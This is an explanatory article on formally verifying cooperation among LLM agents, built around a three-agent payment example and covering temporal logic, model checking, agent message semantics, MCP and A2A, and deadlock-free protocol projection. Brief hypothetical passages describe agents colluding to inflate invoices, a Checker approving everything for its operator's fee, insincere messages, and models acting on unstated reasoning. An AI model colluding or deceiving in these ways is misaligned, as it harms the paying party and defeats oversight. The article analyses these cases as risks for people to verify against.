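# Formal Models and Verification of Cooperation among Autonomous AI Agents

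## What would it mean to prove that AI agents cooperate?

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it for decades to circuits, communication protocols and spacecraft software, where a rare fault can be very expensive. Researchers now apply it to groups of AI agents that delegate work to, check and trade with one another. People use "these agents cooperate" to mean several different things, and what a proof would establish depends on which meaning is used.

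An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts towards a goal with some independence. Most new agents run on a large language model, a system that produces text in response to text. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model as the part that selects and orders the agent's actions, such as calls to other software. The paper lists software engineering, healthcare and customer service among the fields that already use such agents. Some agent actions, such as bank transfers, are hard to undo.

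Agents that work together need a protocol, a set of rules for which agent may send which message, to whom and when. Their designers also need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Many systems have neither. These ad hoc systems coordinate agents through custom code and prompts, the natural-language instructions that developers give to each language model. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that popular toolkits such as AutoGen and LangGraph encode coordination in prompts and workflow graphs without formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what a message or program means). Developers then rely on testing and logs. An ad hoc system may work well, but nobody can prove anything about it until someone writes down what it does and what it ought to do.

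Coordination problems arise when agents share a goal and must fit their actions together, while cooperation problems, in the narrower sense, arise when agents have different goals but could still gain by acting jointly. The literature often uses "cooperation" for both. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) applies the term whenever agents seek to improve their joint welfare, but separates pure common interest from mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes miscoordination among agents with shared goals from conflict among agents with different ones. It adds a third failure, collusion, which is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want.

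### A payment as a transition system

For example, three agents might handle payments. An Analyst reads an invoice and prepares a payment. A Checker approves the payment, refuses it or sends it back for correction. A Payer makes approved payments through a bank. The agents face a coordination problem if one company runs all three for its own benefit. If the Analyst works for a supplier and the Checker for the customer, those two agents have different goals.

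The standard mathematical description of such a process is a transition system. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) defines it as a tuple (S, Act, →, I, AP, L): a set of states S, a set of actions Act, a relation → that gives the moves between states, a set of initial states I, a set of basic facts AP, and a labelling L that assigns to each state the facts that hold there. Six states are enough to describe a single payment.

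| State | Facts that hold | Possible actions and next states |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | none | Analyst submits → Submitted |
| Submitted | requested | Checker approves → Approved; returns → Returned; refuses → Refused |
| Returned | requested | Analyst resubmits → Submitted |
| Approved | requested, approved | Payer pays → Paid |
| Paid | paid | none; all agents have finished |
| Refused | refused | none; all agents have finished |

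Idle is the only initial state. Three moves lead out of Submitted, and the transition system does not specify which one occurs or how likely each is. The Checker is a language model, and nobody can predict what it will decide about a given invoice, so the transition system allows every decision. Whatever holds for the transition system therefore holds whichever decision the Checker makes. Xia and colleagues also allow every decision, so their analysis includes branches that a particular language model would almost never choose.

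Realistic models have the same form but more states. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models the lifecycle of a delegated subtask with eleven states, including "awaiting dependency", "in progress" and "retry scheduled". It also models the host agent that hands out the subtasks, and states thirty requirements for the two models.

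### Three requirements

A run of the payment system produces a trace, the recorded sequence of events, which here means the facts that hold at each step. By convention a finished run repeats its last state for ever, so that every trace is infinite. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer systems in the late 1970s, expresses requirements on traces. It takes the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) and adds operators for time:

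- ○p, "next p": p holds at the next step.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or at some later moment, and p holds at every moment before that.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later moment. It abbreviates *true* U p.
- □p, "always p": p holds now and at every later moment. It abbreviates ¬◇¬p.

A system satisfies a formula when every one of its traces does.

**No payment before approval.** The formula is

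¬(¬approved U paid)

The part in brackets describes a trace in which a payment happens without an earlier approval, and the leading "not" excludes such traces. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Baier and Katoen give a similar example, in which a cash machine must not release money before the customer has entered a correct PIN. Both requirements concern more than a single state, because whether a payment or withdrawal is acceptable depends on what happened before it.

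**Every request is eventually answered.** The formula is

□(requested → ◇(paid ∨ refused))

Whenever a request is open, a payment or a refusal must eventually follow. This is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. Allegrini and colleagues define a similar property for their host agent, AG(request → AF response), where G means "always", F means "eventually", and A means "on every possible path".

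**No deadlock.** A deadlock is a state in which unfinished agents wait for one another and none can proceed. LTL has no operator for "some move is available", so the modeller adds a fact, *stuck*, to every state in which no agent can move although at least one has work left. The requirement is then

□¬stuck

The table contains no such state, but one extra instruction could create one. Suppose the Checker's prompt requires it to get the Payer to confirm that the account holds enough money before making any decision, while the Payer's prompt forbids it to reply about payments that haven't been approved. Each instruction is sensible alone, but together they mean that a payment could never leave the Submitted state.

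Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. Treat a property P as a set of infinite executions. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning that nothing can repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

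for every α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

A log that reads Idle, Submitted, Paid shows that the system broke the approval rule. No finite log can show that a request will never receive an answer, since the answer might still come later. Requiring an answer within two days is a safety property, however, because the requirement fails at an identifiable moment. Deadlock freedom is also a safety property, because it is violated when the system reaches a particular kind of state.

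Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A specification with only one of the two is usually too weak. For example, a Payer that never pays anyone complies with the approval rule.

### How a proof differs from a test

A test shows what happened in particular runs of the system, while a proof covers every run that the model allows. The most common automatic method is model checking, which searches all reachable states for a violation. To check for deadlock, the program starts at Idle, follows every arrow, and examines each new state until none remain. The work grows in proportion to the number of states and moves. For the approval rule, the program must also track whether an approval has occurred. If it finds a violation, it returns the path that led there, called a counterexample.

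On the payment model, the search confirms the approval rule, because the only arrow into Paid comes from Approved. It confirms that no state is stuck. It refutes the requirement that every request is eventually answered, with this counterexample: Idle, Submitted, Returned, Submitted, Returned, and so on for ever. The agents never block, yet the invoice never gets an answer. Such a condition, in which agents keep acting without progress, is a livelock. (Allegrini and colleagues discuss circular delegation, where two agents pass a task back and forth, together with deadlock. By the definitions here it is a livelock as long as both can still act.)

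The designer can either cap the returns or drop the requirement. If the Checker may send a payment back at most three times, the requirement holds, but the model must count returns and so grows from six states to eleven. Xia and colleagues dropped the requirement for their own system and checked no liveness properties, arguing that letting a reviewer reject indefinitely can be valid business logic. That is defensible for a draft report, but a supplier waiting for money would probably want the cap.

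Testing could easily miss the loop. If the Checker never returned the same invoice more than twice during a thousand trial runs, every run would end properly. Faults that depend on the timing of several programs are even harder to trigger. Baier and Katoen report that model checking found five previously unknown errors in a control module of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing missed an error identical to one of these, and it caused a deadlock in flight, 96 million kilometres from Earth.

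### The proof is about the model

Model checking examines a description of the system, so the result is, in Baier and Katoen's words, "only as good as the model of the system". The payment model has no arrow from Submitted to Paid, but a real Payer with the bank credentials can send an unapproved transfer whenever its language model outputs the command. The proof applies to the real system only if something outside the language model prevents this, such as a bank interface that rejects any transfer without a signed approval. The model also assumes that a run never halts while a move is available, but a real Checker can crash.

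Xia and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of checking a protocol in a model carries over to a running system. A language model drafts a protocol, a model checker searches it for faults, and the language model repairs it until the search finds none. The protocol is then turned into prompts for the individual agents. They compared protocols that had passed the check with versions that had not, using the same software to run both, in 270 runs across 15 tasks. Deadlock or livelock ended 31.1% of the runs with unchecked protocols and 14.1% of those with checked ones.

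The check halved the failures, but some deadlocks still occurred, even though it had ruled them out in the model. The count of remaining failures also includes livelocks, which the checker did not look for. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that took steps in the wrong order. Their software blocked messages on undeclared channels but relied on prompts to keep the steps in order. The check also assumed limits on how many messages could wait in a queue, and it guarantees nothing beyond them.

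A proof can also be about the wrong requirement. The formula for "no payment before approval" doesn't cover amounts, so it is still true if the Checker approves 100 euros and the Payer sends 10,000. Deciding whether a formula captures what people meant is called validation, and no search of the model can do it. Language models have so far been unreliable at helping with this. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Such percentages are rough, since the review gives seven of the field's nine main empirical claims its lowest certainty rating. People make mistakes here too. Baier and Katoen note that when engineers formalised the requirements for part of a telephone protocol, 55% of the original informal requirements proved inconsistent.

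### Three claims in one sentence

Even with a faithful model and the right formulas, "the agents cooperate" can mean that their messages are compatible, that each agent has reason to do its part, or that the joint result is good. Each claim needs its own methods, and a proof of one is no evidence for the others.

The messages fit together if every message has a recipient ready for it and no agent waits forever for a message that will not come. Researchers usually establish this through model checking or by using protocols that are deadlock-free by construction. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) prove deadlock freedom for a class of agent programs regardless of what the language models output. The proof, as they state explicitly, does not cover whether those outputs are correct or whether the task succeeds, so agents could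 still exchange a forged invoice without violating the protocol.

A transition system doesn't represent agents' goals, so it can't show whether each agent has reason to do its part. Suppose the Checker's operator earns a fee for each approval. A Checker that approves everything violates none of the three formulas. Finding out whether it would behave this way requires game theory. One has to write down what each party gains from each outcome and check whether the honest plan is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

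The joint result can be bad even when both of those claims hold. Suppose the operators of the Analyst and the Checker share the proceeds of inflated invoices. The messages fit together, and both operators profit from keeping to the arrangement, but the company that pays the invoices loses money. To call a result good, someone must say whom it is good for and compare what the agents did with a standard that does not come from the agents. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, attempt this, but many score only whether the agents finished the task.

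## What does a message between agents mean, and can an outsider check it?

In the payment model, "Checker approves" is only a label on an arrow. It determines which moves can follow, but not what the approval means. The Checker may be reporting that it believes the invoice is genuine, or it may be accepting responsibility if the invoice is forged. If the Payer then pays a forged invoice, the companies involved will probably disagree about which the Checker meant.

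Researchers have mainly defined a message's meaning either by the sender's beliefs and intentions or by the public obligations the message creates. The most popular protocols for language-model agents use neither definition.

### Messages defined by beliefs

In the philosophy of language, a "speech act" is something a person does by speaking, such as asking or promising. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) brought a similar idea to software in the early 1990s (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026, *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*). Each KQML message has content and a separate label, called a performative, such as *ask* or *tell*. The content "invoice 17 is genuine" is a question when labelled *ask* and a statement when labelled *tell*.

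Its successor, FIPA-ACL, came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities. In its standard library of messages, FIPA (2002) gave 22 kinds of message a definition in formal logic. The definition of *inform* is:

⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩

FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

RE: Bⱼφ

- ⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩: agent i informs agent j that the statement φ is true.
- FP, the feasibility precondition: what must hold before i may send the message.
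- Bᵢφ: i believes φ.
- Bifⱼφ: j either believes φ or believes that φ is false.
- Uifⱼφ: j is unsure about φ but leans one way or the other.
- ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ): i does not believe that j already has a view of either kind.
- RE, the rational effect: what i hopes to achieve, which is Bⱼφ, that j believes φ.

The Checker can send an *inform* without first finding out what the Analyst thinks, as long as it doesn't already believe that the Analyst has a view. The rational effect is only an aim, since FIPA lets the receiver decide how far to trust the sender.

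The formula has some odd consequences. For example, the Checker is not allowed to inform the Analyst that invoice 17 is genuine if it believes the Analyst already thinks so, which is likely, since the Analyst prepared the payment. FIPA's *confirm* doesn't help, because it requires the receiver to be unsure. An auditor might well want the Checker to state its finding for the record, but the definitions don't allow it.

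FIPA's equivalent of a promise is *agree*, which it defines as informing the other agent that one intends to do something once a condition holds. A Payer that agrees to pay has therefore only reported an intention, and the definition does not oblige it to pay if that intention changes. FIPA also assumes that senders are sincere. According to a footnote, an agent might have reasons not to be, such as protecting confidential information, but these cases are outside the standard. This is a large exclusion when the agents belong to a supplier and its customer.

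### Why conformance is hard to test

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), Wooldridge asked how anyone could establish that a program respects such definitions. Checking the form of its messages is trivial, but checking their meaning requires showing that the program believes what it asserts, and Wooldridge pointed out that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to an arbitrary program. A complete log of the Checker's messages can't show whether it believes them, because a sincere Checker and an insincere one can send identical messages. In *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages* (2000), Wooldridge considered what an independent observer would need to determine whether a program conforms to a language's definitions. An observer can't determine this for FIPA's definition of *inform*.

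Wooldridge addressed this problem by replacing belief with a notion of knowledge that depends only on program states. An agent's local state consists of its memory and its current position in its program. Agent i knows φ if φ holds in every state of the whole system where i's local state is the same as it is now. In Wooldridge's experimental language, an agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ in this sense.

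This definition is exact, and someone with the programs can check it, but it is very demanding. Suppose a good forgery would leave the Checker in the same local state as a genuine invoice. A Checker that reports "this invoice is genuine" then does not meet the definition, because its program would send the same message about the forgery. It could still report that the amount on the invoice equals the amount on the order it received.

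Access to a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, doesn't remove the original difficulty, because Wooldridge already assumed that the tester had the whole program. Researchers can search a model's internal activity for patterns that predict whether it treats a statement as true. These patterns may be useful evidence of sincerity, but researchers have no agreed rule for when a pattern amounts to a belief.

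Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If the Checker writes "the bank details look wrong, but I'll approve it anyway", the operator has learned something important. If it writes nothing like this, the operator can conclude much less, because a model can act on considerations it doesn't write down. Usually only the Checker's operator can see this reasoning, so a supplier who receives the Checker's messages would have to rely on the operator's account of it.

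### Messages defined by public commitments

The computer scientist Munindar Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, argues that the meaning of a message should rest on something both parties can observe. The basic unit is a commitment, a publicly recorded obligation of one agent to another:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor commits to the creditor that if the condition holds, the result will hold too. This commitment doesn't depend on what the debtor privately believes or wants. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every passenger, although it can't have the goal of boarding all of them.

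Suppose the Checker tells the Analyst on Monday that it will decide on invoice 17 within two days, provided that the Analyst submits the invoice with its purchase order by Friday:

C(Checker, Analyst, submitted by Friday, approved or refused within two days of submission)

Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, describe the stages through which a commitment can pass.

| Stage | Definition | In the example |
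|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor has made the commitment | On Monday, the Checker sends its message |
| Detached | The condition holds, so the debtor now owes the result | On Tuesday, the Analyst submits the invoice and the order |
| Discharged | The result holds | On Wednesday, the Checker approves or refuses |
| Violated | The commitment is detached, and the result can no longer come about as agreed | Thursday ends without a decision |
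| Expired | The condition can no longer hold | Friday ends without a submission |

Returning the invoice for correction doesn't discharge this commitment, so the endless loop of returns that model checking found in the payment model would violate it once Thursday had passed. Without the deadline, the commitment would be a liveness property, and no log could prove a violation. Chopra and Singh regard commitments that can never be violated as undesirable in many settings, and give syntactic rules that exclude them.

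Their language, Cupid, turns each stage into a database query. For violations the query is

violated(c, r, u) = (c ⊓ r) ⊖ u

where c is the event that creates the commitment, r is the condition and u is the result with its deadline. The symbol ⊓ means that both events have occurred, and ⊖ means that the event after it has not occurred in time. An auditor with the message records could run this query without seeing either agent's prompts or weights. A program could also track open commitments during a run, for instance as a graph of obligations.

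Agents can change commitments as well as keep them. The Analyst can release the Checker from its commitment, and the Checker can delegate the task to another agent or cancel the commitment. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, cancelling before the condition holds ends the commitment, while cancelling afterwards violates it.

So far the Checker has only promised to decide. Its approval also contains a claim, and Singh has a second kind of commitment for claims. A practical commitment is about what the debtor will bring about, whereas in a dialectical commitment the debtor stakes a claim that something is the case. On this account an *inform* message creates a dialectical commitment with no condition attached:

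C(Checker, Analyst, true, invoice 17 matches the order)

Judging a message by its public commitment can give a different verdict from FIPA's definition. A Checker that sincerely but wrongly reports a match can satisfy FIPA's formula, even though its public claim is false. A Checker that approves an invoice at random without opening it violates FIPA's formula, but if the invoice happens to match the order, its public claim is true and checking the commitment won't reveal the carelessness. A customer who cares about this should make the checking itself part of the commitment, for example by requiring a line-by-line comparison with every approval.

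Engineers often object that a commitment doesn't force an agent to comply. Singh replies that agents would behave no better if their commitments were unstated, and that stating them at least gives a standard for judging compliance. This is a fair reply, but judging compliance also depends on what the records show. A message log can show that the Checker approved an invoice, but not that the goods arrived. The two parties can also disagree about timing. If the Analyst submits just before midnight on Friday and the message arrives on Saturday, the Analyst will consider the commitment detached and the Checker will consider it expired, so they need to agree beforehand whose clock counts.

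### Order from information

Commitments define what messages mean, but designers also need to state when an agent may send them. The Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), which Singh introduced in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, does this without listing a sequence of steps. The designer states what information each message needs and what information it produces. In slightly simplified notation, and without returns, the payment protocol might look like this:

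```
Payment {
  roles Analyst, Checker, Payer
  parameters out ID key, out amount, out decision, out outcome

  Analyst → Checker: submit  [out ID, out amount]
  Checker → Payer:   approve [in ID, in amount, out decision, out approval]
  Checker → Analyst: refuse  [in ID, in amount, out decision, out outcome]
  Payer → Analyst:   pay     [in ID, in amount, in approval, out outcome]
}
```

An agent can send a message only if it already knows every value marked "in" and doesn't yet know any value marked "out", which it supplies itself. The key, here the ID, identifies each run of the protocol, and each parameter has a single value within a run.

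The order of events follows from these rules. The Payer can't pay before approval, because it needs the approval value, which only the *approve* message carries. The Checker can't both approve and refuse an invoice, because each message would produce the decision. The protocol also covers amounts, which the formula for "no payment before approval" left out. In BSPL the amount has one value per run, so a Payer that sends more than the Checker approved breaks the protocol.

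Singh avoids explicit sequences because they presuppose someone in charge. Lecture slides from his *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (2025) describe control flow as impossible between autonomous parties, because neither controls the other. Each agent in a BSPL protocol instead acts on what it knows locally, even if messages arrive late. In *Tools for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Protocols*, Chopra, Christie and Singh present software that checks such protocols for safety and liveness. In BSPL, safety roughly means that no run can give a parameter two conflicting values, and liveness roughly means that every run can be completed.

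One drawback of this approach is that the Analyst can't correct the amount under the same ID once it has a value, so a protocol with returns would need a second key, such as a version number. Another is that a Payer built on a language model could invent an approval value, so the rules hold only if ordinary software compares each outgoing message with the messages the agent has received. BSPL also remains largely a research language. In July 2025, Chopra proposed the approach as a candidate for standardisation on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards.

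### What MCP and A2A specify

Most current attention goes to two industry protocols. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect language models to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, connects agents to one another. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes what each one provides.

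| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | A local input/output channel or HTTP | HTTP |
| Message format | JSON-RPC, a standard format for calling functions on another computer | JSON-RPC, with messages divided into text, file and data parts |
| Finding out what others offer | A list of tools, data sources and prompt templates, with schemas for their inputs | Agent Cards, which list an agent's skills and its address |
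| Progress of a task | Left to the application | Task states such as completed, failed, rejected and input-required |
| Meaning of the content | Left to prompts and code | Left to prompts and code |

With MCP, a developer could offer the Checker as a tool called *approve_invoice*, with a schema that requires an invoice number and an amount. The schema makes it possible to catch a call without an amount, but it doesn't define what the Checker must examine before it returns "approved". Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Beyond Message Passing* about a tool called *book_flight*. Both sides can follow the schema and still have different ideas of what a booking involves.

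A2A's task states could mislead a careless developer. "Completed" means the Checker has finished its task, whether it approved the invoice or refused it. "Rejected" means the Checker declined the task. A Payer prompted to treat "completed" as approval would pay refused invoices, even though every message conformed to A2A.

Predoaia and colleagues built the same system twice, once with A2A and once with MCP. One agent wrote a software model from a description, two others checked it, and a fourth passed their objections back to the first so it could try again. The A2A version took 1,898 lines of code and the MCP version 1,255. A2A had built-in support for conversations with several turns, while developers using MCP had to track these themselves. In both versions, the developers wrote the rule that both checking agents must approve a result into their own workflow. They tested only this one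 small system and present their findings as design observations. They also note that neither protocol can trace a whole collaboration by itself, one of several missing features that matter for governance.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern across 18 protocols. They distinguish three layers: communication (whether messages arrive), syntax (whether they share a format) and semantics (whether both sides understand them the same way). They rated each protocol's support for three features per layer as full, partial or little. The semantic features were clarifying ambiguous requests, maintaining shared context, and verifying that an action fits what the sender meant.

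Thirteen of the 18 protocols received full marks for transport, but only Agora and PXP received full marks for all three semantic features. MCP did not receive full marks for any of the three. Yuan and colleagues conclude that developers have to supply the missing meaning through prompts, wrappers and custom code, which makes systems harder to connect and maintain.

The overall pattern is plausible, but the individual ratings are rough because the survey bases them mainly on specifications and stated design goals. For example, it gives the agents.json protocol full marks for transport, although it also says that agents.json doesn't define a transport channel. It gives A2A full marks for clarification, but says earlier that protocols like MCP and A2A don't specify how agents should negotiate meaning when a request is ambiguous. Both assessments of A2A are partly right. Its input-required state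 gives an agent a standard way to pause and ask a question, but the language model still has to detect that a question is needed.

### The case against rich semantics

The designers of MCP and A2A had reasons to leave meaning out. KQML and FIPA-ACL specified far more of it, and neither became a general standard for software. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to handcrafted vocabularies that were hard to maintain and to a poor fit with ordinary web services. Even JADE, an agent platform built for FIPA's standards, did not explicitly take the meaning of FIPA-ACL messages into account, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*. Agents on such a platform could exchange *inform* messages without any software checking what the sender believed.

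Singh, too, is sceptical of a general-purpose language, because the same message can mean different things in different trades. A stockbroker's price quote reports the last known price, but a merchant's is usually an offer to sell. That offer might last thirty days for industrial supplies and one minute for an airline ticket.

Natural language handles this variety well. With a language model, an agent can read an unusual invoice, ask about a missing page and interpret an answer that no designer foresaw. But natural language is slower and more expensive to process than a fixed format. According to Sander and colleagues, the designers of Agora argue that no protocol can be maximally versatile, efficient and easy to adopt at once. One compromise is to let agents agree on a format when they need one, as two of the nine protocols that Sander and colleagues examined do.

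These are good reasons not to give every message a formal meaning, but they are weaker reasons not to define the few messages that move money or shift responsibility. The Analyst and the Checker could discuss a discrepancy in ordinary language, while *approve*, *refuse* and *pay* had fixed fields and stated commitments. If the Checker writes "looks fine, go ahead once the bank has confirmed the account", a Payer driven by a language model may take this for an approval. Software would therefore have to enforce the boundary, for example through a payment interface that accepts only the formal *approve* message.

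## How can agents be guaranteed not to block one another?

Agents can agree on what every message means and still wait for each other forever. This happened when the Checker needed the balance before approving and the Payer needed approval before giving the balance.

Language models also deadlock in experiments. *DPBench* (2026) tests them on the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra described in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can ever pick up a right one. With five agents acting at the same time and no communication, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. More rounds of discussion, a better strategy in the prompt or a different group size brought Gemini's rate close to zero, but a single round of messages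 just before acting made no measurable difference. Newer models may do better, but a low failure rate in tests does not guarantee that agents will never deadlock.

Researchers have two main ways to guarantee that agents don't block one another. They can write one protocol for the whole group and derive each agent's program from it, or they can write the programs separately, then search for deadlocks and repair them.

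### Deriving each agent's program from one protocol

The Checker and the Payer blocked each other because their instructions put the same steps in different orders. Bollig and colleagues rule this out with a language in which the designer describes the whole group's behaviour in a single text. Software then extracts each agent's part, a step called projection. Their Python implementation is ZipperGen.

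The language builds on message sequence charts, a type of diagram that the International Telecommunication Union standardised for communication protocols. Each participant has a vertical line, its lifeline, with its events in order from top to bottom. Arrows between the lifelines represent messages. A chart shows a single execution, so a protocol with decisions and loops corresponds to a set of charts. ZipperGen's protocols combine five constructs:

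- msg A(x) → B(y): A sends x, and B stores it as y.
- act A: y = f(x): A carries out f by itself.
- P₁; P₂: P₂ follows P₁.
- if c@B then P₁ else P₂: B alone decides which branch to take.
- while c@B do P₁ exit P₂: B alone decides whether to repeat P₁ or go on to P₂.

The *act* steps are opaque. The function f could be a call to a language model, a bank transfer or a person's decision, and the theory assumes only that it returns values of the right type. Every branch and loop also has a named decider, which matters because no agent can see another's private data. Without returns, the payment protocol is:

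```
act Analyst: invoice = prepare()
msg Analyst(invoice) → Checker(invoice)
act Checker: (approved, reason) = check(invoice)
if approved@Checker then
    msg Checker(invoice) → Payer(invoice)
    act Payer: receipt = pay(invoice)
    msg Payer(receipt) → Analyst(receipt)
else
    msg Checker(reason) → Analyst(reason)
```

Projection gives each agent one column of this table:

| Stage | Analyst | Checker | Payer |
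|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | prepare the invoice, send it to Checker | receive the invoice | nothing |
| Check | nothing | run *check* | nothing |
| Decision | receive *true* or *false* from Checker | send *true* or *false* to Analyst and Payer | receive *true* or *false* from Checker |
| If true | receive the receipt from Payer | send the invoice to Payer | receive the invoice, pay, send the receipt to Analyst |
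| If false | receive the reason from Checker | send the reason to Analyst | nothing |

Each message in the designer's protocol becomes a "send" in one agent's program and a "receive" in another's, and does not appear in the third agent's program. The messages in the decision row are not in the protocol. ZipperGen adds them by identifying which agents take part in either branch and having the decider send each of them a control message with the outcome.

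### Why agents must learn which branch was taken

Without the control message, the Payer couldn't tell a refusal from a slow Checker, so after a refusal it would wait for an invoice that never comes. The Analyst receives its next message from the Payer after an approval and from the Checker after a refusal. If its program waited for the receipt, a refusal would leave it stuck.

Letting each agent read whichever message arrives first is simpler and would be enough for the Analyst here, but it fails in a workflow that Bollig and colleagues describe. A Planner writes a plan and decides whether a human Reviewer should see it. If so, it sends the plan to the Reviewer and then to an Executor. The two work at the same time and report to an Orchestrator, which should read the Reviewer's critique before the Executor's result. If the Orchestrator reads messages as they arrive and the Executor finishes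 first, the run can no longer finish in the way the protocol requires. A control message from the Planner prevents this by indicating that a critique is coming, so the Orchestrator leaves the result in the queue until it has read the critique.

Loops raise the same issue. If the Checker could return invoices for correction, only the Checker would know whether another round was coming, so it would have to tell the Analyst in every round. ZipperGen sends these messages only to agents that take part in the loop.

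### What the proof guarantees

Let D be the group of projected programs running together. Bollig and colleagues call D deadlock-free if:

for every partial execution M of D, there is a complete execution M′ of D with M ≤ M′

Here M ≤ M′ means that each agent's events in M are the beginning of its events in M′. So however far the agents have got, they can still finish. Bollig and colleagues prove this for every protocol in which the types of the data match. They also prove that, apart from the control messages, the complete executions of D are exactly those of the original protocol. In the payment protocol, *pay* comes only after the Checker has approved, so this order also holds when the three agents run separately.

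The proof works through the language construct by construct. The hardest case is P₁; P₂, because agents move from P₁ to P₂ at different times. In the review workflow, for example, the Executor may start work before the Reviewer has opened the plan. The central result, the Zipper lemma, shows that the agents still in P₁ can always complete it consistently with what the others have already done in P₂. Bollig and colleagues checked all their results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The check covers the theorems about the language but not the Python code that implements it.

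The guarantee also means only that the agents can always still finish, and they may nevertheless run forever. A protocol with the endless loop of returns counts as deadlock-free, since the Checker could still approve after each return. The theorems cover only finite executions and assume that every loop ends. A designer can ensure this with a counter, as Bollig and colleagues do in an example where two language models discuss a diagnosis for a limited number of rounds.

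They also assume that every model call returns. If the Checker's call never returns, the Analyst and the Payer wait indefinitely. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. But ZipperGen can recover from a crash of the whole program, because it saves messages, decisions and results in a database, and a restarted run can continue from the recorded history.

### Session types

Projection is older than ZipperGen and is central to multiparty session types, which extend the idea of a type in programming. An ordinary type specifies what kind of data a piece of code accepts or returns, and software can check this before the code runs. A session type specifies which messages a program sends and receives, and in what order. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (2025) explains that the designer writes a global protocol and projects it into a local type for each participant.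 Developers can then write the participants' programs separately, as long as each program passes a check against its local type. This would suit a supplier and a customer who don't want to share their code.

However, *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) defines this kind of projection as a partial function, which means that some protocols have no projection. Standard methods require an agent that isn't involved in a decision to behave consistently in both branches. The Payer acts after an approval and does nothing after a refusal, so these methods would reject the payment protocol until the designer added a message telling the Payer about refusals. ZipperGen's control messages do this automatically but add some traffic. Researchers have proposed several projection methods for session types, and *What is a Good Projection?* (2026) points out that the choice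 of method largely determines both the correctness of the resulting system and the amount of computation needed.

Language models create a further difficulty because a type checker examines code and cannot predict which message a model will produce. *Concordat* (2026) handles this by changing the options it gives the model on each turn. For example, a Payer that has not received an approval would not have the payment tool.

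### Searching for deadlocks and repairing them

TraceFix, the system in which Xia and colleagues have a language model draft and repair protocols, takes the other approach.

The draft begins with a topology, which lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them. For the payment example, the topology could list the three agents, a lock that lets only one agent at a time change the accounts, and a channel from Checker to Payer that carries only the labels *approve* and *balance_query*. Software checks the topology for simple errors, such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.

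The language model then writes each agent's behaviour in PlusCal, a notation similar to pseudocode. Where an agent has to make a judgement, the program uses an "either … or …" statement. A translator turns the PlusCal program into TLA+, a specification language for systems whose parts run at the same time. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, explores every decision and every order in which the agents could act, within set bounds. It checks for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, and locks still held or messages still unread at the end.

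In simplified notation, the conflicting instructions for the Checker and the Payer would be:

```
Checker: receive(invoice); send(balance_query); receive(balance); send(approve)
Payer:   receive(approve); receive(balance_query); send(balance); pay
```

TLC would return a short counterexample in which the Checker receives the invoice, asks for the balance, and then waits for *balance* while the Payer waits for *approve*. TraceFix gives such a counterexample to the language model, which edits the PlusCal program, and TLC checks the new version. Here the repair is to move *receive(approve)* to just before *pay*. A designer using ZipperGen couldn't have made this mistake, because a single text sets the order of the two messages for both agents.

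Real counterexamples can be much harder to find by hand. In one of Xia and colleagues' tasks, seven agents write a survey paper. The data analyst's program ends after serving each researcher once. If the reviewer then asks a researcher for a revision, the researcher requests new data from the analyst, which has already stopped. The researcher waits for the data, the reviewer for the revision, and the editor for the reviewer. TLC reached this deadlock after 97 steps. After two repairs, it searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

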